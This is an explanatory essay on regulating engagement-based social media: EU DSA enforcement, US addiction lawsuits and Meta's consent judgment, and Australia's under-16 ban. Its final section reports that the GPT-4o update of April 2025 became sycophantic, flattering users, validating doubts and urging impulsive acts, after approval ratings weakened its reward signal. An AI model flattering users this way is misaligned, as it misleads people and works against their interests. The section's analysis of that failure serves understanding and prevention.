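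X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million. The corrections that followed concern its paid blue checkmarks and what outsiders can learn about the platform. The fine did not address how X ranks posts.

A separate investigation concerns Grok, the chatbot on X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children that Grok produced. It seems that an assessment before launch should catch a feature this dangerous. The Commission stopped TikTok Lite's rewards early, but Grok's images had spread before anyone intervened. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve against more contested harms if they can't enforce the law in a case like this one.

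The shopping sites have received larger fines than X. The Commission fined Temu €200 million over its risk assessment, and in July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal products (Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). The Temu decision is more relevant to social media because it confirms that the Commission can punish a company for failing to study its own recommender. But regulators can buy an unsafe toy and test it, which makes harm from a shop much easier to prove than harm from social media.

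### Six years without a new default

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal | Binding effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Commission proposes the DSA | – | – |
| August 2023 | Duties begin for the first large platforms | 2 years 8 months | Users gain an option without profiling |
| February 2024 | Main TikTok case opens | 3 years 2 months | None |
| August 2024 | TikTok's commitment to withdraw Lite rewards | 3 years 8 months | None |
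| February 2026 | Preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design | 5 years 2 months | None |
| November 2026 | Preliminary findings on TikTok's ranking | 5 years 11 months | None |

Changing a default feed will probably take several more years. The deadline for X's data-access changes falls about two and a half years after the preliminary findings against it. If the TikTok case moves at the same pace, TikTok will have to finish changing its ranking around May 2029, and a court challenge could delay that further.

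A company can profit from the delay. Suppose a platform earns a fifth of its worldwide turnover in the EU, and a calmer ranking would reduce its EU turnover by 5%. The change would cost it 1% of worldwide turnover a year. If the case lasts four years and ends in a fine of 1% of annual turnover, the company gains 3% of a year's turnover by waiting. With the maximum fine of 6%, it loses 2%. After a final decision, the Commission can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance, five times what this company would gain by not complying. The rules are therefore weakest before the decision, when the company pays only legal fees for keeping the old ranking.

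The maximum fine is large enough to matter to TikTok. Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, and 6% of that is about $11 billion.

The Commission has also proposed regulating recommender systems more directly. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Read literally, "solely" would allow a feed that took 99% of its score from predicted engagement and 1% from a survey. If the law takes as long as the DSA did to go from proposal to first application, it will first apply in about May 2029.

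### Vague duties, lawful speech and American pressure

The DSA does not define a "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measure for a video feed, so a company acting in good faith could struggle to know when it has done enough. In July 2025, the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines to help clarify a separate duty, under Article 28, to keep minors safe. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, finds that the proposed KIDS Act adds another layer to already dense rules.

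There is a good case for leaving the duties broad, because a law drafted in 2020 with a list of forbidden features would probably have missed Grok's image editing. But broad duties also mean the Commission has to build each case from the beginning, and officials said they spent two and a half years developing their tools for investigating platforms. Some of this work should make later cases faster, and officials are already looking beyond TikTok.

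Self-assessment is a bigger weakness in the rules than vagueness, because the companies have the best data and also the strongest reason to rate a risk as medium. Audits help only if the auditor can question the measure a company chose as well as the figures it supplied. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to make companies prove that their designs do not exploit users. A simpler improvement would be to standardise the measures, so that every platform had to publish, for example, how often its feed shows long runs of videos on sensitive themes, with and without its safeguards.

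The fines on X, Temu and AliExpress punished deceptive labels, missing information and failures over illegal goods, so they don't support American officials' claim that the DSA is censorship. The claim has more force in the "For You" case, because all the videos in it are lawful. EU officials stress that they don't want TikTok to remove any of them, but a cautious company could respond by demoting everything about depression, including people's accounts of their recovery. Facebook did something similar when it demoted news as a whole. Asking TikTok to stop using viewing time in its recommendations is safer, because the change would affect every subject. The risk to speech is probably greater under the part of Article 34 about elections and civic debate, where a regulator could be tempted to favour its own side.

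The United States has also tried to obstruct enforcement. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's request that the EU's General Court annul the company's fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision. The pressure has not stopped it from bringing cases, and in December it issued new findings against Meta.

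American pressure may have affected which cases move fastest and how large the fines are. X's fine is the smallest of the three. The other two companies fined, Temu and AliExpress, are Chinese-owned, as is the company facing the first challenge to engagement-based ranking. The breaches and the companies' revenues differ too much for this to prove that the pressure had an effect. A final decision ordering Meta to change Instagram's ranking would be much better evidence that American pressure has not weakened the law.

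## What have lawsuits over addictive design changed?

In August 2026, while the European Commission was still building its case against TikTok's feed, Meta agreed with American states to limit how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram and to pay the states at least $12.2 billion. For years before that, most lawsuits over social media's effects on users had ended before a jury heard them.

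### Why the suits kept failing

Section 230, the 1996 law that ended the Rohingya refugees' case, bars claims that treat an online company as the publisher of its users' posts. Because any harm from a feed came through posts that other people had written, judges tended to dismiss these claims, usually before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. The law therefore helped companies keep those documents private as well as avoid paying damages, and it took a whistleblower to reveal what Instagram's researchers had found about teenagers.

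The First Amendment's protection of free speech was another obstacle. A newspaper has a right to choose what it prints and in what order. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority took a similar view of platforms that arrange a feed by their own rules about content. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Engagement-based ranking comes close to that description, so how far the First Amendment protects it remains unsettled.

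Plaintiffs also had to prove causation, which is harder for one person than for a population. If a feed adds one case of depression to every ten that would have happened anyway, there is a 9% chance that it caused any one depressed user's illness. A civil plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so on statistics alone the product would have to more than double the risk. Jurors also hear about her life, and California law requires only that the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. But the company can still argue that other difficulties in her life caused it.

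### Suing over the product

Lawyers found a way past Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the parents of boys who had died in a high-speed car crash sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. Companies have a duty to design reasonably safe products, and Snap could have met that duty without changing anything its users posted.

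Families and school districts made the same argument about autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications, beauty filters and weak age checks. They also claimed that companies had failed to warn users, since a company can tell people that its app may be habit-forming without removing or moving any posts.

The strategy worked only in part. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who oversees thousands of these cases, ruled on the disputed features one by one. She let the plaintiffs proceed over weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter faces. She held that Section 230 barred design claims over the endless feed, the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, and algorithms that promote compulsive use, although plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned about them. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of ranking when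 it ruled against the Rohingya refugees in April 2026. It is therefore much easier to bring a design claim over a beauty filter than over the order of posts.

State attorneys general had a simpler route because consumer protection laws punish companies for misleading the public. A state can win by showing that Meta said one thing about safety while its staff knew another, without proving that the feed made any particular child ill. Internal slides that are weak evidence of harm can be good evidence of what staff knew.

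### Two verdicts in two days

New Mexico won the first big verdict on 24 March 2026. The state had accused Meta of misleading people about how safe its apps were for children, and the jury imposed penalties of $375 million. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so that is the maximum penalty for 75,000 violations. A later order to pay $567 million brought New Mexico's awards to $942 million, the total TechSpot reports.

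A Los Angeles jury returned its verdict the next day, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., assigning Meta 70% of the responsibility. Meta's share, about $4.2 million, is roughly what the company earned in eleven minutes of 2025.

The verdict mattered because K.G.M.'s was a bellwether trial, a test case that shows how similar lawsuits are likely to go. More than 3,000 cases are waiting in the California state courts, and another 3,000 or more are before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). If every plaintiff in the state group won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion, and if only one in four did, they would owe $4.5 billion. To agree on a settlement, each side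 needs to know the plaintiffs' odds of winning. One verdict is weak evidence of those odds, because plaintiffs who would win only one case in four would still have a 25% chance of winning the first.

Meta and Google asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, and she refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The appeal could affect thousands of other cases if the higher court rules on how far the design argument avoids Section 230.

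No other individual's case has produced a verdict. The plaintiff whose trial was due in July settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap, then dropped the case against Meta. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

### The consent judgment of 26 August

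The states' case began with an investigation that attorneys general announced in November 2021, two months after the Facebook Files. Twenty-nine states sued together in October 2023, and others sued separately. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, was already testifying and Mark Zuckerberg was due to follow. Meta had warned in a filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely, if not impossible.

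The two sides had negotiated for more than two years and reached terms a week after the trial opened. Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered them on 26 August as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Its lawyers secured a clause that the deal sets no precedent in states that did not join or in other countries, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

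Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined a settlement with Meta. The company will pay them at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, so some reports give a total of about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

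Officials called the agreement the biggest consumer protection win since the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, Orlando Weekly reports. Meta can afford the guaranteed payments, which each year equal a little over two days of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The main changes apply to users aged 13 to 17 in the participating states:

| Change | Setting | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined | On, unless a parent lifts it | Access |
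| No use between midnight and 6 a.m. | On, unless a parent lifts it | Access |
| Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use | On | Feature |
| Like and reaction counts hidden | On, unless a parent changes it | Feature |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Blocked | Feature |
| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off; parents can require it | Feature |
| Chronological feed | Off, unless a teenager or parent chooses it | Ranking, for those who choose it |

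The two-hour daily limit doesn't count messages or videos of at least 22 minutes. A girl who spends an hour and 50 minutes a day scrolling through Instagram, 45 minutes messaging her friends and 25 minutes on one long video uses the app for three hours without reaching the limit. The exceptions make sense if the danger is the feed itself, since talking to friends is probably the most valuable thing teenagers do on the app, but many parents will be surprised that the limit allows three hours of use.

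Meta's lawyers and the states anticipated other workarounds. The two-hour limit covers all of a teenager's accounts that Meta can link, and the app may not suggest messaging or a long video to a teenager who has just reached the limit. Meta must also get better at recognising teenagers. Within a year, any commercial age checks it uses may mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15.

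Precise targets like these are an advantage over the EU's rules, which leave each company to decide what counts as a "reasonable" measure. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), an independent auditor with wide access to information will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns straight to the attorneys general. Meta must report, for instance, how well the pauses work for teenagers who average more than 60 or 90 minutes a day. However, these measures only track use, so a teenager's sleep or mood could get worse without any of them changing.

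There is also some doubt about the individual remedies. Instagram's own trial of hiding like counts found no change in overall measures of well-being. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, describes features such as like counts and cosmetic filters as only "ostensibly" harming some teenagers' sense of self-worth. The evidence for time limits is better, but it comes from small trials on young adults.

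### The feed underneath

The agreement does not change the weights in Meta's default ranking formula or the headline metrics its engineers use to tune them. A teenager who opens Instagram and changes no settings will therefore see posts in the same order as before, for up to two hours a day. Adults get the same feed with no time limit.

Meta must give teenagers an easily accessible option to set their default to a "Non-Personalized Feed", which shows posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. The company must offer this option within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, without favouring either answer. A user would get about 20 offers between their thirteenth and eighteenth birthdays, unless they turn the reminders off.

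This is a better choice than the EU has secured, but most teenagers will probably leave the ranked feed on. Parents who supervise an account can turn on the chronological feed, and their child then needs approval to switch back. The chronological feed may therefore first reach children with attentive parents, and those children are probably not the most at risk.

The ranking probably stayed in place because the states wanted rules they could explain to parents and check with a clock, while Meta wanted to keep its formula. The states also had little evidence with which to insist on a change, since no trial has shown that a different ranking improves teenagers' mental health. Section 230 does not explain the outcome, because a company can consent to things that a court might be unable to order. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that plaintiffs could not base design claims on missing time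 limits or night-time blocks either, and Meta agreed to both. It could lawfully have agreed to a new ranking objective for teenagers in the same way.

The time limit might weaken Meta's reason to make the feed as absorbing as possible, because once a teenager has used up two hours, a more absorbing feed can't increase their scrolling that day. But Meta would still benefit from moving a teenager from 40 minutes to 90, and Instagram tunes its ranking on overall metrics that include adults.

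### What the rivals have to do

Meta argues that teenagers who meet a limit on one app "simply move to another", and its 2020 election experiments support this. The consent judgment addresses this with a matching clause. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become bound by equivalent rules, Meta's limit falls to an hour a day on each of its apps and the night-time block widens to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5 billion of the states' money depends on the same condition, and also requires each of the three companies with annual profits above $10 billion to owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments.

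A single holdout can stop the limits from tightening. Each rival gains by refusing, because it keeps its own teenage users and may pick up some of the time that Meta's users can no longer spend on Meta's platforms. Meta has mixed motives too, because it pays the $5 billion only if every rival agrees, but their agreement would also remove most of its competitive disadvantage. EPIC, an American privacy group, calls the new commitments an improvement but points out that roughly 30% of the money is not guaranteed.

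The states can put pressure on the rivals by suing them. In September 2026 TikTok settled with Alabama for at least $100 million. That is about the size of payment the matching clause requires, since Minnesota, which has a slightly larger population, stands to gain $93 million from the clause. A state could also meet the condition on time limits by passing a law that binds all three companies, though the law would face a First Amendment challenge that a voluntary agreement avoids.

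The clause can extend to new companies that reach 5 million American teenagers a month and an average of 30 minutes of use a day. It excludes messaging apps, video games and AI chatbots, so teenagers could switch to those without affecting the terms.

### After the settlement

In a separate case in New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about matters including privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and counted 43,899,720 violations. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219 billion, but in October the judge, Francis Mathew, reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, according to Hendricks's *'No corporation is too powerful'* (2026). That would add $3.75 billion in the first year, three times what Meta owes the 47 states annually. Meta has said it will appeal, and a higher court may well reduce the penalty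 again.

The second Los Angeles trial then ended without a verdict. Two teenagers, an 18-year-old from Mississippi and a 16-year-old from Illinois, were to present their cases to one jury. They said they had begun using YouTube as early as age three and the other apps at around nine. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before the trial, Meta settled with the Illinois teenager two days after jury selection began, and Snap settled on 2 November. The terms are confidential.

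Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that such settlements defeat the purpose of test cases, because a sample yields no data if its parties opt out. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska thinks the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but fear a massive verdict from jurors who dislike them. If he is right, a settlement is poor evidence that a company expected to lose on the science.

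Settling also keeps documents out of the public record. Sarah Gardner, who runs the child safety group Heat Initiative and has long criticised Snap, believes the company settled for that reason. She can't know its motives, but whatever they were, the public doesn't see the documents. The public learned about Project Mercury, the study Meta abandoned after its pilot, from documents unsealed in the school districts' suit. A confidential settlement reached early enough might have kept the study hidden.

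### Objections from both sides

Some critics think the states accepted too little. Florida, which helped lead the investigation, is not among the 47 states in the settlement. Neither are Texas and New Mexico, which pursued Meta on their own. Carolina Rossini, a law professor at the University of Massachusetts, told Bansal that nobody should confuse "a wave of settlements with systemic accountability". Private suits from families and school districts continue because the states gave up only their own claims.

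Other critics think the courts have already gone too far. The day after the Los Angeles verdict, Techdirt, a technology blog that has criticised Meta for years, argued in *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that people celebrating the verdict should consider what they were supporting. The free speech argument is that design and content are hard to separate. Autoplay would hook nobody if every video were dull, so a jury that blames autoplay may really be judging the videos. If every choice about presentation counts as product design, Section 230 protects very little, and a small forum that can't afford a trial may remove anything a plaintiff could complain about.

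This argument is strong against complaints about ranking, because ranking means choosing which speech people see. It is much weaker against complaints about a notification sent at 2 a.m. or a filter that reshapes a girl's nose. The consent judgment mostly covers features where the argument is weaker. Its two-hour limit does restrict what a 17-year-old can read and write, but Meta agreed to it and a parent can lift it.

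The doubts about causation remain. One jury has decided that Meta and YouTube harmed one woman, but the average effect on users could still be close to zero if the harm falls mainly on a vulnerable few. The states' trial could have tested the question in public for weeks, with experts from both sides cross-examined, but it stopped after about a week.

### Five years from investigation to effect

The states sued Meta 23 months after opening their investigation, and the case took almost 34 more months to reach trial. The consent judgment came four years and nine months after the investigation began. Meta then had until late December 2026 to add the pauses and the chronological option, and until late February 2027 to make most of the other changes, about five years and three months after the investigation began. Instagram's researchers had circulated their slides on body image in the autumn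 of 2019, two years before the investigation.

The judge signed the order almost five years after the Wall Street Journal published those findings. A girl who turned 13 on the day of publication will turn 18 before the two-hour limit takes effect.

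## What do age limits and access bans change?

Australia's Parliament moved much faster than the American courts. In November 2024 it received and passed a bill to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, without waiting for a verdict against any company. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Three months later, more than eight in ten Australian children aged 10 to 15 were still using the restricted platforms.

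### How the Australian rule works

Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from creating or keeping accounts. According to *Social media age restrictions*, a guide from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, a court can fine a company up to A$54.6 million for failing to do so. Children and parents face no penalty, but parents cannot give permission for an account. The regulator thinks the duty covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube, Reddit, Twitch and Kick, among others. Online games and standalone messaging apps are exempt, and children may still watch public videos without logging in.

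The law lets companies choose how to check age. They can infer it from how someone uses the app, estimate it from a selfie, or check a bank record or identity document. They cannot rely only on the birth date a user types in. The regulator wants them to move to a stronger check whenever a weaker one leaves doubt.

eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, describes how some companies fell short. At least one invited users who had already said they were under 16 to prove otherwise with an age check. Estimates from faces are least reliable near the cut-off, so many 14- and 15-year-olds would pass. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five. If a check wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in five, to take an invented figure, and each attempt were independent, 67% would get through within five attempts and 89% within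 ten. Real attempts use the same face, so the gain from repeating them is probably smaller.

### What changed in three months

Before the law began, eSafety and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. They plan to follow these families for two years with surveys, interviews and data from the children's phones. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the first results, from 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered the survey before the law began and again in March or April 2026.

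Several official figures have circulated, and they measure different things:

| What it measures | Before | After | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts removed or restricted | – | 4.7 million by mid-December 2025 | Platforms |
| Children aged 8–15 with an account | 49.7% | 31.3% | 898 parents |
| Children aged 10–15 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% | 803 children |
| Children aged 10–15 who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% | The same 803 children |

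The 4.7 million figure counts accounts, and many children had several, including some they no longer used. The 37% in The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* comes from parents' answers, while children's answers show a fall of 20%. The children's answers are probably more accurate, because by the spring survey a third of parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks did not know it, up from 23% before the law.

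The regulator's other well-known figure, that about seven in ten children kept their accounts, covers only those who had an account on a given platform before the ban. In the children's survey, a similar share of those who had an account before the law, about 71%, still had one.

Most children who still had an account didn't need ingenuity to keep it. Half of them said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said the check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, a service that can disguise which country someone is in.

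The law may have had side effects. The share of children who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 41% to 52%, and online gaming also increased. Children's wellbeing barely changed, which is unsurprising. If leaving social media improves wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly what the small trials found, and 4.4% of children leave, the average rises by less than 0.01 standard deviations, too little for a survey of 4,000 children to detect. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the law's effects from ordinary changes between November and March.

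In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 408 adolescents before the law and three months after. They compared those just under 16 with those just over, since the two groups should differ little except in whether the law applied to them. They found no detectable gap in social media use at the age cut-off, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

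The study by Barnes and colleagues does not show that a simple ban is ineffective, although one expert told the Science Media Centre, in its *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, that such studies do. Barnes and colleagues planned their sample to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, so they could easily have missed a fall of ten points. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Companies had also barely begun to enforce the ban at the time of the study.

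### How many friends have to leave

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, estimated how many 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. In their survey, 63.8% of that age group had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of Australians aged 16 to 18:

compliance = 1 − (63.8 ÷ 87.1) = 27%

Social media use normally rises with age, so some of the 27% might not have been using it anyway. A comparison with Americans of the same age, 97.5% of whom used these platforms, gives 35%.

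The team then asked a second group of teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would too. Those under the ban said 68% on average, but believed only 30% were complying. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate from the spread of answers that compliance would hold steady at only about 15%, and they expect it to fall. Teenagers also thought those who complied were less popular, which gives the others another reason to stay on social media.

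What teenagers say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do, and attitudes have shifted a little. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who said most kids their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, which is still far from a majority leaving. Bursztyn and colleagues, two of whom hold shares in the screen-break company Nomo, suggest adding measures such as time caps, bans by school year instead of age, and payments to individuals.

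### Enforcement

The regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by mid-2026. In August the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, still said only that action was likely (MLex, 2026). eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* explains that the regulator has no "fine-issuing button". It must persuade a court that a company's systems fell short of reasonable steps, and finding children with accounts is not enough.

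The maximum fine equals about an hour and 40 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue. In June 2026, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells promised to raise it to A$99 million and give the regulator more power to demand information (*Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*). A larger fine will matter only if the regulator can win a case. The government was due to put the new investigative powers to Parliament in September (Angus and Parker, *Australia’s social media ban has an enforcement problem*).

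On 3 November 2026 the High Court began hearing two challenges to the law, one from Reddit and the other from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)).

### Other countries

Many governments have followed Australia without waiting for its results. The table draws on Barnes and colleagues, The Star, The News and AAP, an Australian news agency.

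| Country | Minimum age | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | Government announced plans in June 2026 |
| France | 15 | National Assembly passed a bill, with provisions for parental consent |
| Malaysia | – | Putting a limit into practice in 2026 |
| Indonesia | – | Minister announced restrictions for 2026 |
| Denmark, Poland, Slovenia, Spain | – | Considering proposals in mid-2026 |
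| New Zealand, United Arab Emirates | – | Introducing or considering limits |

Britain's online safety minister said the government would apply a lesson from Australia by asking for "highly effective age assurance" instead of reasonable steps, according to Central FM.

### The same feed for everyone else

Even a perfectly enforced age limit does not change the ranking objective. A hypothetical platform has 1,000 Australian users, 80 of them under 16. If 27% of the under-16s comply, 22 people leave and the other 978 still see a feed built to the same objective. If all 80 comply, 920 people still see that feed, and each child joins them on turning 16.

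Defenders of the law reply that delay is valuable in itself. In eSafety's *Australia makes history with the social media minimum age*, Inman Grant calls it a "reprieve" from design features that keep children hooked. If social media does most damage around puberty, as Haidt and Rausch suspect, waiting a few years could prevent much of the harm even if the feed stayed the same. But nobody has tested that idea on young teenagers, and the best causal study found harm among college students, who were already past 16. The early results are also least encouraging for the children whom delay should help most, since Barnes and colleagues found no fall in daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds.

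A second reply is that losing young users will push companies to build better products. The regulator says the aim is to keep companies with harmful designs away from children until their services are "safer by design". The law originally did little to reward companies for making that change. In March 2026 the communications minister amended the rules to cover only platforms with a "recommender feature", a "logged in feature" or both. Digital Policy Alert notes that services with none of the listed features are exempt, so a company could win back Australian children by removing those features.

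This test is the closest the law comes to regulating the ranking, but a company that kept its recommender and gave it a better objective would apparently gain nothing. Losing the children may also be cheaper than removing the features. If, for example, under-16s brought in 3% of a platform's Australian revenue and removing the features for everybody cost 5%, the company would lose less by excluding under-16s. That could change if a dozen large countries adopted the same test, or if companies feared losing people who would otherwise have formed the habit of using the platform as children.

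The third reply, and I think the best one, is that lawmakers can set an age limit without proving which feature does the damage. European officials took more than five years after proposing their law to reach their first preliminary findings on TikTok's design, while Australia's Parliament passed a ban in less than a month. The objection that a ban ignores the ranking also depends on the ranking being what harms teenagers, but the college study found harm from a version of Facebook that had no ranked feed. If the trouble comes from constant comparison with classmates, keeping children off the platform is a more direct remedy than reordering the posts they see.

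A ban cannot show which feature caused the harm. If Australian teenagers become happier by 2028, regulators would still not know whether a different ranking would have done as much for the 16-year-olds and adults who remain on the platforms. Australia plans to address design through a separate law, a digital duty of care that would require platforms to prevent harm.

### Privacy, isolation and lost protections

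A platform can't find its under-16s without checking some older users too, so the law affects adults' privacy. Reddit raised this in the High Court, where its lawyer also called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026)). The regulator correctly answers that Australia has not required any single technology, or more personal information than necessary. But by criticising the companies, it pushes them from typed birth dates and selfies towards bank and identity checks, so stricter enforcement will probably reduce privacy further.

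Critics also fear that the ban will isolate children. The evidence so far is mixed, and most of the reported effects are mild. Two-thirds of the children in the regulator's survey said the restrictions had not affected them, and teachers had not seen the harm to vulnerable pupils that some people expected over the summer holidays. But Bursztyn and colleagues found that teenagers who complied had more trouble keeping up with friends and felt more bored, though they also reported less pressure to check their phones and more good time with family and friends. A partly enforced ban is hard on these teenagers because their friends are still online. If everyone left together, much of this difficulty should disappear.

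Children who stay on a platform despite a ban may lose protections that companies built for their age group, such as Instagram's Teen Accounts. A 14-year-old in Australia can no longer openly hold one, so she has to pass as older. If she claims to be 18, the app will treat her as an adult. If she watches without logging in, the recommender gets less information about her, but her parents lose any controls attached to her account. Meta's American settlement instead lets 13-year-olds keep their accounts but limits their hours, so the company has less reason to lose track of their age.

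## Does the same pattern hold for AI assistants trained on approval?

The clause in Meta's settlement that extends to new companies excludes AI chatbots, so a teenager who has used up two hours of Instagram can open ChatGPT instead. Developers train these assistants partly on what users seem to like, much as platforms tune feeds on what users click. Critics worry about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the users' interests. A little flattery in every conversation would be a diffuse harm that is hard to spot in any single one.

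### How ratings get into an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a model trained on ordinary text into ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, which the company can learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

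The balance between the signals shapes the result, as the weights do in a feed. With only two signals, the sum might be:

reward = quality + (w × approval)

In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Each answer's total is its quality score plus w times its approval score. If w is 0.5, the candid answer scores higher, 1.05 to 0.95. If w is 1, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.40 to 1.30. The order changes at 0.75, so a modest change in w can turn a candid assistant into a flattering one.

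Training an assistant on approval changes what it writes for everyone, including people who never rate its responses, whereas a recommender can only reorder posts that other people wrote.

Approval diverges from people's interests mainly because they rate an answer before they experience its consequences. Someone who asks about a business plan because she can't judge it will also struggle to judge the reply. Enjoyment also fades with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions of an open model for a few minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth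 the gap was 4 points. They never found the warmer versions more helpful. Developers usually collect ratings on single conversations, when warmth has its greatest advantage. Kirk and her colleagues note the similarity to social media recommenders.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

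OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a more detailed account on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

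Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of these results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

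A trial that counts thumbs and visits cannot reveal that a model is earning them by flattery.

OpenAI's correction was far better than anything Facebook did about its 2018 ranking. OpenAI acted without a court order, after user complaints and its own monitoring, and withdrew the model that the new signal had helped to train. This changed the objective, which is the kind of change social media companies have resisted most. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

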